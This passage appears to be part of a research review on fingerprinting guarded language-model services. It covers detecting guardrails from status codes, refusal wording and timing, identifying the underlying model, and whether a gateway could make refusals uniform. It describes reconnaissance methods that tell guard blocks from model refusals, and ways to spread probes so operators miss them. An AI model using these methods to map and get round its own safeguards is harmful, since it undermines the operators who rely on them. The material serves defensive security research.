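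Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, objected that attackers usually study their own copy of a program. They can run it as often as they like before approaching a real target, so the target's owner may see only the attempt that works. Swire had replied that attackers sometimes cannot get a copy, for instance when the software runs only on someone else's system. Aitel's objection is therefore strongest for widely available products. For these, the product's name may be the most useful thing an operator can hide, because an attacker who knows it knows which program to study.

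### Leaks and slower repairs

Secrecy can also hurt defenders. A company that has to repair a program on millions of computers can hardly explain the flaw to everyone who must install the repair without some attackers learning of it too. Swire also argued that openness speeds up repair, because a maker whose flaws are public has a reputation to protect. Monopolies and government agencies face less of this pressure, so Swire expected them to keep more secret than is good for society. Swire offered no measurements to support this economic reasoning.

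Disclosure also does measurable harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws published through full disclosure with attacks on flaws published through a more limited process. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher.

Both arguments concern flaws, not product names. A name helps an attacker only in combination with a flaw, and publishing the name does not tell the maker what to repair. An operator can hide which product it uses while the maker publishes and repairs that product's flaws. The operator then has to install the repairs promptly, because outsiders who do not know what it runs cannot warn it.

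### What ignorance costs an attacker

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from CITP, a Princeton technology policy center, argues that the kind of secret matters more than the amount of secrecy. Designers can calculate how long a random key would take to guess, but they cannot predict how hard a secret design will be to guess. A product's name is more like a very short key, because an attacker can often list the possible names.

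Suppose that a system runs one of *k* products, all equally likely, and that the attacker has one reliable attack for each. The attacker tries them one at a time and can tell when one has worked. The right attack is equally likely to be at any place in the order, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + *k*)/*k* = (*k* + 1)/2

For ten products this is 5.5. An attacker who knows the product needs one try, so ignorance costs 4.5 extra tries on average.

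Under these assumptions, an attacker who tries the most likely products first needs at most (*k* + 1)/2 tries on average. The average reaches that limit when all products are equally likely, because the attacker then has no reason to try one before another. If one product has 55 percent of the market and nine others have 5 percent each, the average falls to 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 + 3 + … + 10) = 3.25 tries. An attack that works on several products would lower it further, as would a fingerprint that rules some products out.

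If a try takes a second and nobody reacts, a few more tries hardly matter. They matter when each one is expensive, when the number is limited, or when someone may notice. For example, suppose that each failed try carries a probability *d* that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker gets to try number *j* only if the previous *j* − 1 failures went unnoticed, which has probability (1 − *d*)^(*j* − 1). Averaging over the *k* possible places gives

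chance of success = (1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*)/(*kd*)

An attacker who knows the product succeeds on the first try in every row below.

| Response to failed tries | Chance of success when guessing among ten products |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Shut out after three failures | 30% |
| 20% risk of being shut out after each failure | 45% |
| 50% risk of being shut out after each failure | 20% |

Hiding the name can therefore make good monitoring considerably more effective, but it adds almost nothing without monitoring. The table assumes that the attacker cannot come back under another identity, but Schmitt and Schinzel's use of other people's browsers shows how an attacker might do so.

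Hiding also helps less when attackers share what they learn. If a hundred attackers target the same system and the first one posts the answer, the other 99 need only one try each, so the average falls from 5.5 tries to (5.5 + 99)/100, or about 1.05.

The bound does not apply to an attacker who has one new exploit and doesn't care whose machine it works on. If 1,000 out of 10,000 machines are vulnerable, an attacker without an accurate list of them can still reach every one by sending 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Hiding helps the owners of those machines only if the extra traffic slows the attacker down or reveals the attack before it reaches them.

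Beck advised administrators to install all patches and secure the machine before disguising it, and to treat the disguise as a way to deter attacks, not prevent them. Removing a version number from a banner takes little effort, though some add-on programs read the banner to check whether they are compatible. Software that rewrites a machine's traffic is a larger commitment because it can slow a busy site or contain its own security holes, and attackers may learn to recognize the disguise if the software becomes popular.

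## What do the responses of a guarded language model give away?

When a guard blocks a request, the sender still gets a reply, as with a web application firewall. That reply can differ from an ordinary one in status code, wording or timing. Anyone who compares enough replies may learn that a guard is present, how it blocks and roughly what it looks for, even if the operator has never mentioned it.

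### Traces of a block

HTTP signals come from the software that turns the guard's verdict into a web response. Microsoft, for example, returns error 400 for a blocked prompt, while other services add a header or change the structure of the response. These signals are incidental because an operator can change them without affecting what the guard stops. Some services return 200, the code for success, with a polite refusal in the body, so the HTTP layer looks much like that of any other answer.

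Wording reveals a guard mainly through repetition. If a guard sends the same sentence for every block, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, its reply can't reflect the subject of the prompt. A model that writes its own refusal will usually vary the phrasing and may mention the subject. A single stock apology could come from either, but ten identical apologies for ten unrelated requests probably come from a guard.

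Timing depends on where the guard sits. Checking a text is fairly quick, while writing a long answer can take several seconds. Microsoft estimates that its guards add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they intervene. In the production tests of *Persona Guardrail*, at least 90 percent of checks took less than 100 milliseconds at every load, although the slowest 1 percent took longer than that at 30 requests per second.

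Suppose an input guard and an output guard each take 0.1 seconds. The main model takes 0.5 seconds to start and 0.02 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), and the service sends each reply only when it is complete.

| Reply | Length | Total time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 300 tokens | 6.7 s | 22 ms |
| Model refusal | 20 tokens | 1.1 s | 55 ms |
| Block by the input guard | 20 tokens | 0.1 s | 5 ms |
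| Block by the output guard, after a full answer | 20 tokens | 6.7 s | 335 ms |

An input guard's block arrives early for the same reason as a firewall's. An output guard's block takes as long as the answer it replaces, so its total time looks normal, but nearly seven seconds is unusually long to wait for one short sentence. The table also shows that total time is a poor signal by itself, because a model's refusal is short and so also arrives much sooner than a full answer.

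### Detecting a guard with 40 prompts

Hackett and Garraghan combined all three kinds of signal in a method that requires no prior knowledge of the guard or the model. They tested it on nine guards, six ways of blocking and three main models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the resulting 162 configurations with a control that had no guard.

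In their company's account of the work, Hackett and Garraghan say each test used 40 prompts. Ten were harmless and showed how the system normally behaved. The others came in three sets of ten: prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training) and toxic language. These 30 prompts were meant to trigger a guard without also causing the model to refuse.

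The method then looks for differences between the harmless set and each of the others. For features that are either present or absent, such as an error code, it uses Fisher's exact test. Suppose that all ten injection prompts return an error and none of the harmless ones do. If errors had nothing to do with the type of prompt, the chance that all ten would fall on the injection side is

1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756

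or about five in a million. C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten prompts out of twenty. For measured quantities such as response time, the method uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This takes the share of replies that had arrived by each moment, compares the two sets, and finds the largest gap between them.

Ten prompts per set are therefore enough if the guard blocks nearly everything in one set, but they are much less informative about a lenient guard. If only five prompts return an error and all five are injection prompts, the probability of that split arising by chance is C(10, 5) / C(20, 5), or about 1.6 percent. That isn't convincing evidence when the method tests many features at once, since a few are bound to look unusual by luck. Hackett and Garraghan allowed for this and still found differences with p-values below 0.001 for every guard they tested.

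The method detected the guard in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms on the control. HTTP signals alone detected 67 percent, because some ways of blocking changed nothing visible in the HTTP layer. That figure is consistent with four of the six ways leaving a trace there. A language model that judged the text of the replies scored 86 percent, but it also reported a guard in 33 percent of the unguarded controls. Timing was useful supporting evidence, but it raised false alarms when an unguarded model gave shorter replies to malicious prompts.

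The perfect score is less surprising than it looks because the 162 configurations reused the same six ways of blocking with every guard and every model, so they were not independent tests. The evidence about false alarms may also be weak. If the control was each of the three models without a guard, the judge's 33 percent false-alarm rate was one mistake in three tests, and the combined method made none in three. A method that raised a false alarm on half of all unguarded systems would still pass three such tests one time in eight.

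### Telling a block from a refusal

After detecting a guard, the method stores the combination of signals that accompanied the blocks, such as a status code or a recurring sentence. It can then check later refusals for that combination. It identified the correct combination for all six ways of blocking. On 100 new prompts, it distinguished guard blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98 percent.

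F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of replies labeled as guard blocks that really were guard blocks. Recall is the share of real guard blocks that the method labeled as such. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 100 refusals are guard blocks, and the method labels 50 refusals as blocks and is right about 49. Precision and recall are both 49/50, so F1 is 98 percent. A method that labeled every refusal a guard block would have perfect recall but only 50 percent precision, giving an F1 of 67 percent.

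Five of the nine guards reached 100 percent. If the average gives each guard equal weight, the other four averaged about 95 or 96 percent. That is still accurate enough for a tester deciding which layer to examine or an attacker deciding which one to target.

The method also compared results across the three malicious sets to determine what each guard detects. The findings broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. One guard that its vendor described as detecting prompt injection showed a weak response to jailbreaks, which is understandable because the two overlap. An outsider can thus learn that a guard exists and which broad categories it covers. Identifying the product takes other evidence, which Yang and colleagues get from the guard's decisions.

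Thirty of the 40 prompts are requests that a guard should flag, so an operator who records blocks by account would have a fair chance of noticing the test. An attacker could spread the prompts over several accounts or days, but the operator might change the configuration in the meantime.

Hackett and Garraghan also have a commercial interest in the result, since their research comes from Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. Mindgard advertises *GuardBuster* as a way to test guards inside a customer's own system, and such tests are easier to sell if ordinary refusals are hard to interpret. An independent replication on live services would be valuable, particularly where several guards work together, because Mindgard itself warns that multiple defenses can produce similar responses.

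### What providers disclose on purpose

Developers who call a provider's API directly may not need any of this, because some providers document how their guards respond.

| Service | How a guard block appears | What else the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Status 400 for a blocked prompt; status 200 and the finish reason "content_filter" for a blocked answer | Category of harm, severity, and whether the filter blocked the text |
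| Amazon Bedrock | A message that the customer has written | Through Infor's interface, whether the guard flagged the input or the output |
| Anthropic | Status 200 and the stop reason "refusal" | Usually a policy area, with a short explanation |

Azure's reports are the most detailed of the three. With annotations on, Microsoft returns a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, whether or not it blocks the text. The hospital's developer could see that the filter rated a nurse's notes "low" for self-harm and let them through, while the usual setting blocks "medium" and "high". The level shows how close a request came to the limit, which an outsider would otherwise have to work out from many passes and blocks. Customers set their own limits, so they learn little from the annotations that they couldn't look up, but an application that forwarded the annotations would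 give the same information to anyone who used it.

Anthropic uses a different response format for each layer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a stop reason for a classifier block, error 400 for a request that fails input or copyright validation, and ordinary text for a refusal by the model itself. The stop reason thus lets a developer see the distinction that Hackett and Garraghan had to infer. This may not hold for every model, since Anthropic's guide to its Fable 5 model distinguishes classifier blocks from model refusals but describes both as appearing in the stop reason.

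The categories are informative too. Besides "cyber" and "bio", they include two that protect Anthropic's business at least as much as the public: "frontier_llm", for requests that could help develop competing AI models, and "reasoning_extraction", for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences or machine learning can also trigger the matching category. When the category field is empty, the developer knows only that a classifier intervened.

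Billing can also give away information about a refusal. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, including those in the "bio" category, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for such refusals in other categories, such as "cyber". Anthropic says the charged categories had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. Someone who could see the charges but not the category field could therefore narrow down which classifier had responded. The charges also make repeated probing more expensive, which the network defenses described earlier were not designed to do.

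These fields exist because developers have to handle a guard's intervention. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises them to retry a refused request on another Claude model, which usually produces an answer, so a user may never see the refusal. Some agent software also passes these distinctions along. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has separate stop reasons for a guard's intervention, content filtered by a safety mechanism, and a classifier's refusal.

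Even when a provider discloses its guards, users can't always tell where a refusal came from. A developer reported on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that they had turned off Azure's content filters but still received a stock apology with the status "incomplete". Jha (2025), a moderator there who knew the service well, replied only that the model itself had probably refused.

### Identifying the main model

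An outsider trying to understand the whole stack may also want to identify its main model. Asking the model is about as reliable as reading a banner that anyone can edit. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that only a few models, mostly open ones, identified themselves correctly. Several others claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

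LLMmap, named after nmap, identifies a model from the way it answers a small set of questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from any one model whatever instructions its operator has added. That consistency is hard to achieve because the operator's instructions, the randomness in the model's output and any documents the application supplies can all change the answer. Nmap could look up an exact response, but LLMmap needs a trained classifier that converts questions and answers into lists of numbers and learns which patterns belong to which model.

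Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications built on 42 model versions. They trained the classifier on one group of operator instructions and settings and tested it on another, so that it could not rely on memorizing a particular application. With eight questions, the classifier identified the right version 95.3 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. Accuracy was about 90 percent with three questions and improved little beyond eight. It was lowest for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at around 85 percent, mainly because the classifier confused that model with close relatives, such as a version that another company had trained further.

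LLMmap can also store fingerprints of models that were not part of its training, much as nmap's users add new operating systems to its database. Accuracy for such models averaged 81.2 percent. This figure matters more outside the laboratory, because developers release new models all the time. Pasquini and colleagues also identified models accurately using ordinary instructions picked at random instead of unusual questions, although they needed more of them.

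Later tests were less favorable. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) compared how well LLMmap and the paper's own method could pick the right model from 27 candidates. The tests covered 12 hidden models, each with 18 sets of instructions for services such as medical advice or shopping.

| Method | Right model ranked first | Right model in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 74.1% |
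| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 92.1% |

LLMmap's reference fingerprints in this test came from models with one general set of instructions. When the fingerprints came from a variety of services and there were only 12 candidates, LLMmap's score rose to 57.4 percent, and AdaptPrint's was 87.0 percent. LLMmap therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely the reference conditions match the real ones. Nearly all of the 27 models in this test were missing from LLMmap's original 42, so LLMmap's original result of 81 percent is a fairer comparison than its 95 percent.

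AdaptPrint tailors its questions to the service's subject and compares the answers with those that known models give in the same context. This accounts for some of the influence of the operator's hidden instructions, because the comparison starts from what the service wrote. Li and colleagues needed two requests to the service for each starting question. Accuracy was between 56 and 66 percent with one starting question and 80.6 percent with three. The average cost was about $0.044 per service.

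Guards interfere with LLMmap much more than with AdaptPrint. Li and colleagues found that a guard against prompt injection flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions, and a guard against jailbreaks flagged four. A filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and service. AdaptPrint's questions set off neither of the first two guards, and only 3 of 54 were off-topic. An input guard may hide the main model by accident, since a blocked question never reaches it, but a method that asks ordinary questions largely avoids being blocked. AdaptPrint's six requests would also be much harder to find in a log than Hackett and Garraghan's 30 malicious ones.

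AdaptPrint did badly on one model from Xiaomi, largely because that model's long answers lowered the measured overlap between texts. It also assumes that one model answers every request, which is false if a service sends different requests to different models. Li and colleagues think two questions on the same topic would often go to the same model, but they did not test this systematically. The assumption could also fail if a service retries a request on a fallback model.

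An observer may not know whether the hidden model is among the candidates, and some candidate will rank first even if it is not. AdaptPrint can return no answer when the top two scores are too close. Requiring a larger gap between them rejects more models from outside the candidate set but also discards more correct answers.

Models adapted for a special purpose are harder to trace to their parent model. AdaptPrint ranked the right parent first in 8 of 12 tests, but these involved only two adapted versions of a single Llama model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tried LLMmap on a similar task with 22 adapted models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 and among the top three for 11.

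Simple metadata gives less reliable results. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, and models that divide text in the same way will have the same counts. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that matching counts can show that two services divide and package text alike, but are a poor guide to the model's family. The test had worked perfectly during development. On new data, it could assess only half of the pairs, and it recognized only half of the related pairs among those. Hackett and Garraghan's 100 percent also deserves some caution, since a method can do very well on the systems used to develop it and worse on new ones.

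Knowing the model can also reveal something about its guards. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* publicly states that classifiers check this model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes block legitimate requests. An outsider who recognizes Sonnet 4.5 behind a service can therefore infer, without triggering these classifiers, that they are probably present. Conversely, if an application passes on the stop reason "refusal" with the category "reasoning_extraction", the main model is almost certainly one of Anthropic's.

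## Can every refusal be made to look alike and take the same time?

Most of the traces in a refusal come from the software that delivers it, so an operator could remove many of them at the gateway, which every response passes through on its way out, just as every packet passed through Smart and colleagues' scrubber. A scrubbing gateway would give every refusal the same status code and response structure, remove identifying headers, count tokens the same way, and take the wording from one source. It could also make every refusal take the same time. The aim is to hide which layer refused, since the caller can always see that the request was refused.

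### Telling a refusal from an answer

The packet scrubber applied the same rules to all traffic, regardless of what a packet meant. The gateway has to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, because it must leave the ordinary answers unchanged. Guard blocks are easy to find, since the guard outputs a verdict. A model refusal usually arrives as ordinary text, so the gateway needs another classifier to recognize it. If that classifier mistakes a cautious answer for a refusal, the user loses a useful answer. If it misses a refusal, an observer can compare the model's own wording with the gateway's standard text.

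The gateway could instead leave the model's refusals alone and make guard blocks resemble them, by asking the main model to write the refusal whenever a guard blocks a request. This follows Houmansadr and colleagues' advice to run the real program instead of imitating it. But if the gateway shows the model the blocked request, the model may answer it, which the guard was meant to prevent. If the gateway withholds the request, the refusal can't mention what the user asked about, as the model's own refusals often do.

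### Status codes, fields and headers

The simplest choice of status code is 200, because model refusals already have it. Using it for every refusal would remove the difference between Microsoft's error for a blocked prompt and its normal status for a blocked answer. However, monitoring based only on error rates would then miss blocks. Anthropic, which already returns 200 when its classifiers block something, warns developers about this and tells them to track the stop reason instead, but a scrubbing gateway would remove that too.

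To make the response structure uniform, the gateway has to remove every field that names a guard or its reasons. These fields include Microsoft's severity levels and Anthropic's policy areas. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* documents two more, the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" and an optional trace of the guard's assessment. The gateway also has to remove such fields from batch results, because Anthropic marks refused requests there with the same stop reason as elsewhere.

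Developers have built software that depends on these fields. After a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic requires the application to reset the conversation, for example by removing the message that triggered the block, or the refusals will continue. An application that can't tell a block from an ordinary reply will keep sending the offending message. Every later request the hospital's nurse makes in the same session could then fail, however harmless.

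Automatic retries would stop working too. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can pass a refused request to a second model, but only if a safety classifier caused the refusal. Anthropic attaches a credit to some refusals so that the developer doesn't pay twice for processing the same prompt. In AWS's version of the service, this credit is in the field that describes the refusal, so removing the field also removes the credit.

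The gateway could take over some of this work by dropping the blocked message and retrying the request itself. Anthropic already offers to retry on another model and marks the response when it does. A gateway could remove the mark, but the customer would then sometimes get another model's answer without knowing it. The answer would also take longer and might have a different style, so an observer could still notice the switch.

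Headers are the easiest part to make uniform, because few applications need to know which filter handled a request. The gateway can still put a reference number in every response, in the same format whether the service answered or refused. The operator's staff could use the number to look up which layer refused, but an outsider would learn nothing from it.

These steps would not be enough by themselves, because Hackett and Garraghan's method also detected guards that left no trace in the HTTP layer.

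### Token counts and bills

AWS's sample response to a blocked request for Anthropic's Fable 5 model contains no text and lists 106 input tokens and one output token. If the model had written the refusal itself, the response might list 40 output tokens. Putting the same sentence in both responses would not hide this difference, so the gateway also has to replace the output count with the number of tokens in the text it sends.

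The bill is harder to make uniform. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, when the filter stops an answer, the customer pays for the prompt and for all the text the model had produced by then. A 20-token apology could therefore be billed as 300 tokens, and a customer who compares the bill with the response could tell that the model wrote something that never arrived. The operator can hide this by charging only for the apology, but then it has to absorb the cost of the other 280 tokens.

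To make refusals look alike, Anthropic would have to stop using different billing rules for different classifiers. It would have to either charge for every block, including false alarms in the categories where they are more common, or charge for none and lose a deterrent against repeated attacks.

### One source of wording

If the gateway also used the guard's stock message for model refusals, the wording would no longer reveal which layer refused. Rotating only the guard's message among ten stock sentences would help much less, because an observer could collect all ten.

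A second language model could also reword every refusal. The closest experiment, in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025), used rewording to hide the identity of the main model. It covered nine small open models, each of which LLMmap had identified correctly in at least 18 of 20 attempts. Another of the nine, picked at random, reworded each model's answers, with instructions to remove identifying details but keep the meaning.

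To check that the meaning survived, they converted the original and the reworded text into lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when the texts differ more in meaning.

Kurian and colleagues tried seven versions of the instructions. With the best one, LLMmap identified the right model 24.4 percent of the time, at an average similarity of 95.6 percent. With the worst, it was right 47.4 percent of the time. Accuracy also varied by model, from 5 to 45 percent. With the best instructions, LLMmap identified the rewording model instead in 17.2 percent of attempts.

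Rewording made identification harder, but LLMmap's 24.4 percent accuracy is still more than twice the 11 percent expected from random guessing among the nine models. Kurian and colleagues warn that a pattern may emerge over many tests. If LLMmap spread its wrong answers evenly over the other eight models, then in 50 tests it would name the right model about 12 times and each of the others about five times. Real errors would be less even, so the observer might need more tests or settle on the wrong model.

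The team also tested the defense against three questions chosen with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). LLMmap misidentified each model between 5 and 15 times, apparently out of 20, so rewording seems to have worked less well against better questions. A tool trained on reworded answers would probably identify models more accurately still.

These tests used ordinary answers, and rewording those is a problem when the exact words matter. A summary that changed a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams could still have a very high similarity score. Kurian and colleagues tried adding a third model to judge the rewording, but it was slow and inconsistent and provided little information beyond the similarity score.

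Rewording only refusals would cost less than rewording every response, and refusals contain fewer facts that rewording could damage. But a rewording model that preserves meaning also preserves one clue to which component refused. If the main model's refusals mention the subject of the request and the guard's stock apology does not, the same difference will remain after rewording. To remove it, the rewording model would have to write each refusal from scratch, with the same information in every case.

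### Holding every refusal for two seconds

The gateway can remove the difference in timing by holding early refusals until a fixed deadline. Suppose an input guard blocks one request after 0.1 seconds and the model finishes refusing another after 1.5 seconds. The gateway would send each refusal 2 seconds after its request arrived.

| Refusal | Ready after | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| Block by the input guard | 0.1 s | 1.9 s |
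| Model refusal | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |

If guard blocks make up nine of every 14 refusals, the average extra wait per refusal is (9 × 1.9 + 5 × 0.5) / 14 = 1.4 seconds. If the service refuses 1 percent of requests, the average wait over all requests rises by only 0.01 × 1.4 seconds, or 14 milliseconds. That is less than half of what the random delay added in the earlier network example.

But the 14 milliseconds are an average, and only refused requests are delayed. A nurse whose notes often trigger the filter would wait nearly two seconds longer for each refusal.

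A tenth of a second is realistic for a fast guard. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes Uber's production guard, reports a median check time of 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on load, and a 99th percentile of 77 to 104 milliseconds. These figures exclude network and application time. The guard's model writes a single token, either allow or block, so a check should take about the same time whichever verdict it reaches.

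Before the guard's model runs, Uber's system also rejects prompts that are too long for the guard, about 2.1 percent of production traffic. The gateway would have to delay these rejections too and give them the standard wording, but then the developer would not know that a shorter prompt might work. Reporting the real reason would reveal the guard's length limit, which may be much lower than the main model's.

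The deadline has to be later than almost every refusal, and some stacks are much slower than the one in the example. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a guarded model that classifies entries in security logs. The input guard blocked requests in about half a second, while requests that passed all three checks took about 10 to 15 seconds. A model refusal would presumably have to pass the same checks, so when the input guard blocked a request, the gateway would need to wait until at least 15 seconds had passed before sending the refusal.

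Refusals that miss the deadline are also informative. Uber's guard would hardly ever take more than 2 seconds, so a refusal after 2.3 seconds almost certainly came from a later layer. The gateway could hold late refusals until 4, 6 or 8 seconds had passed, which would hide their exact timing but still show that they were late.

A system could instead delay only suspicious users. *Mirage* (2026) applies a similar idea to a different leak. Language model servers store some of their earlier work, so a prompt can get a faster response if someone has recently sent similar text. An outsider can use this to learn what other people have asked. On one small model, making every fast response as slow as an ordinary one raised latency from about 44 to 476 milliseconds. A small allowance of undelayed responses avoided this slowdown for normal users.

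An allowance would work less well for refusals. With a gap of 1.4 seconds, a single undelayed refusal usually reveals which layer responded, so an attacker could learn something from each new account. *Mirage* also considers an attacker who waits between probes until the system's record of suspicious activity has faded.

### Streamed answers

The two-second deadline works only if the service sends each reply whole. If it streams replies, a model refusal appears word by word, while an input guard's block can arrive all at once. The gateway could send the block in pieces too, but it would still have to delay the start of a model refusal. It can't delay only refusals, because it has to send the first words before the rest of the reply shows whether the model is refusing.

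The gateway could hold the first 20 tokens of every reply before deciding. At 20 milliseconds per token, as in the earlier example, this would raise the average wait for the first words by about 400 milliseconds instead of 14, because it would also delay the 99 percent of requests that the service answers.

Output guards for streamed text cause a further problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the guard scans each piece of the answer before the user receives it, which adds some delay. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each piece immediately and stops the stream when the guard finds something unsuitable. Microsoft offers a similar choice, and in its asynchronous mode the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The application then has to remove whatever it has already displayed.

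In either mode, a guard may intervene after the user has read part of the answer. The gateway can't make this look like a typical model refusal, since it can't take back the text. An apology added at that point would look unusual, because models rarely stop mid-sentence to apologize. The point where the text stops also gives the observer a rough idea of what triggered the guard.

The operator could avoid visible cutoffs by holding every answer until the output guard had checked all of it, but users would then no longer see answers as the model wrote them. The output guard's block would also come only after the model had finished the whole answer, at 6.7 seconds for the 300-token answer in the earlier table and at more than 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens. To hide this delay, the gateway would have to hold every refusal at least as long.

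Many developers would probably not accept that. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, addresses complaints that Azure's filtered text arrives slowly and in large pieces. It passes on a solution from users, switching to the asynchronous filter, which makes uniform refusals harder.

### When length reveals a refusal

Delaying a refusal at the gateway does not change how long the model worked on it, and an observer can sometimes measure that time directly. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied servers on which different customers use separate GPUs. One customer's program could estimate how long another customer's model was writing from small delays in the program's own memory access, without sending the model any requests or seeing its responses.

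The program could recognize refusals only if they were shorter than answers. The results below use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and for answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unreliable, with no run better than chance |
| Mistral-7B | No signal |

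Mistral-7B refused only 2 of the 22 prompts meant to provoke a refusal and answered most of the others at full length, so there was no difference in duration to measure. Llama's refusals were much shorter than its answers, but the program had trouble separating one response from the next. Song and colleagues also found no leak from a widely used production setup, because its memory traffic came in short bursts. The attack is therefore far from general, but it shows that a uniform delay at the gateway cannot hide a short refusal from someone who can observe the model as it runs.

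A network eavesdropper may also be able to use the length of a streamed reply. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to infer what a conversation was about, and tested ways to prevent this. On a scale where 100 percent means perfect detection, sending tokens in groups of five lowered the eavesdropper's score from 98.2 to 94.8 percent for one OpenAI model. Adding fake packets at random intervals lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. The paper still describes fake packets as preferable to constant timing, which would slow the text for every user.

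An operator could remove the clue by making refusals as long as answers, for example by having the model keep writing text that nobody receives. This would use computing time on requests the service has already decided to refuse. Separating customers' memory traffic, one of the defenses Song and colleagues propose, would counter their attack without lengthening refusals.

### An observer who adapts

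Even if all refusals look alike, an observer can study what happens next. Anthropic warns that later requests may also fail if the conversation history still contains a message that a guard blocked. If the model itself refused the message, it may answer the next one normally. Identical refusals can therefore have different consequences, much as some TLS servers revealed a difference only in how they handled later messages. The gateway could remove the refused message from the history in both cases, but the model would then sometimes lack information that the user had already provided.

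The observer can also compare streamed replies, complete replies and batch jobs. If these pass through different software, a field that the gateway removes from one may still appear in another.

Small timing differences would be less useful to an observer. A gateway that releases every refusal by the same clock might leave a difference of 0.1 milliseconds. By the earlier sample-size estimate, an observer would need about 157,000 refusals of each kind to detect it, and an operator who monitors refusals at all should notice that many.

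A uniform response can become a fingerprint. If only one gateway product sends its refusals after exactly two seconds, the delay identifies the product. OpenBSD's fingerprint list similarly includes traffic that a firewall has normalized. The guard behind the gateway may still be hidden, but only if many operators use that gateway with different guards.

None of these measures changes which requests the service refuses. Hackett and Garraghan's malicious prompts should trigger only a guard. If a service refuses nearly all of them, an observer has good reason to suspect that it uses one, even if every refusal has the same wording and arrives after exactly two seconds.

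## Can a guard's pattern of decisions be hidden?

Even if a gateway makes every refusal look alike, an outsider can still see which requests are refused. The operator can't hide that pattern without answering requests the guard would have blocked or refusing ones it would have passed.

A guard's pattern of decisions identifies it only if other guards decide differently. Khakpour and colleagues could identify firewalls this way because the products differed in how they handled packets with unusual flags. Guards also tend to agree on plain cases and differ on unusual ones. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, compared the open guard WildGuard with an OpenAI model that judged whether answers were harmful. The two agreed on 98.3 percent of single exchanges but only 62.1 percent of longer conversations. Most of the disputed answers gave partial help with a harmful request presented as fiction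 or role-play. WildGuard counted partial help as harmful, but the judge's strict label did not. When the judge's label also counted it as harmful, agreement on the longer conversations rose to 77.9 percent.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) measured how often guards wrongly flagged harmless texts. These are the average rates for some of the guards on one legal test set, which covers the California Bar.

| Guard | Harmless texts flagged |
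|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 1 | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 89.6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 60.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 63.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0% |
| Amazon Bedrock's guard | 11.3% |

ShieldGemma looks lenient here, but *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards on other material, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content. Because an overall block rate depends on the test material, it is a poorer fingerprint than the particular inputs a guard blocks. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of the same material (14, 17 and 20 percent), but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

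Some of these differences are reasonable. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open guard from Alibaba with a separate label, "Controversial", for inputs that one policy might allow and another forbid. Such inputs can help an observer tell guards apart. In principle, two of them are enough to separate four guards, if one blocks both, one blocks neither, and the other two each block a different one.

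### Recognizing a guard by its verdicts

Yang and colleagues used such differences to build a test called AP-Test, which checks whether a service uses a particular guard. The test sends inputs that this guard should block and other guards should pass, then counts the refusals. It doesn't depend on the wording or timing of the refusals, so the uniform gateway would offer no protection.

The result is a match score. If the candidate by itself blocks a share *c* of the test inputs, and the service refuses a share *r*, then

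match score = (min(*r*, *c*) / *c*)²

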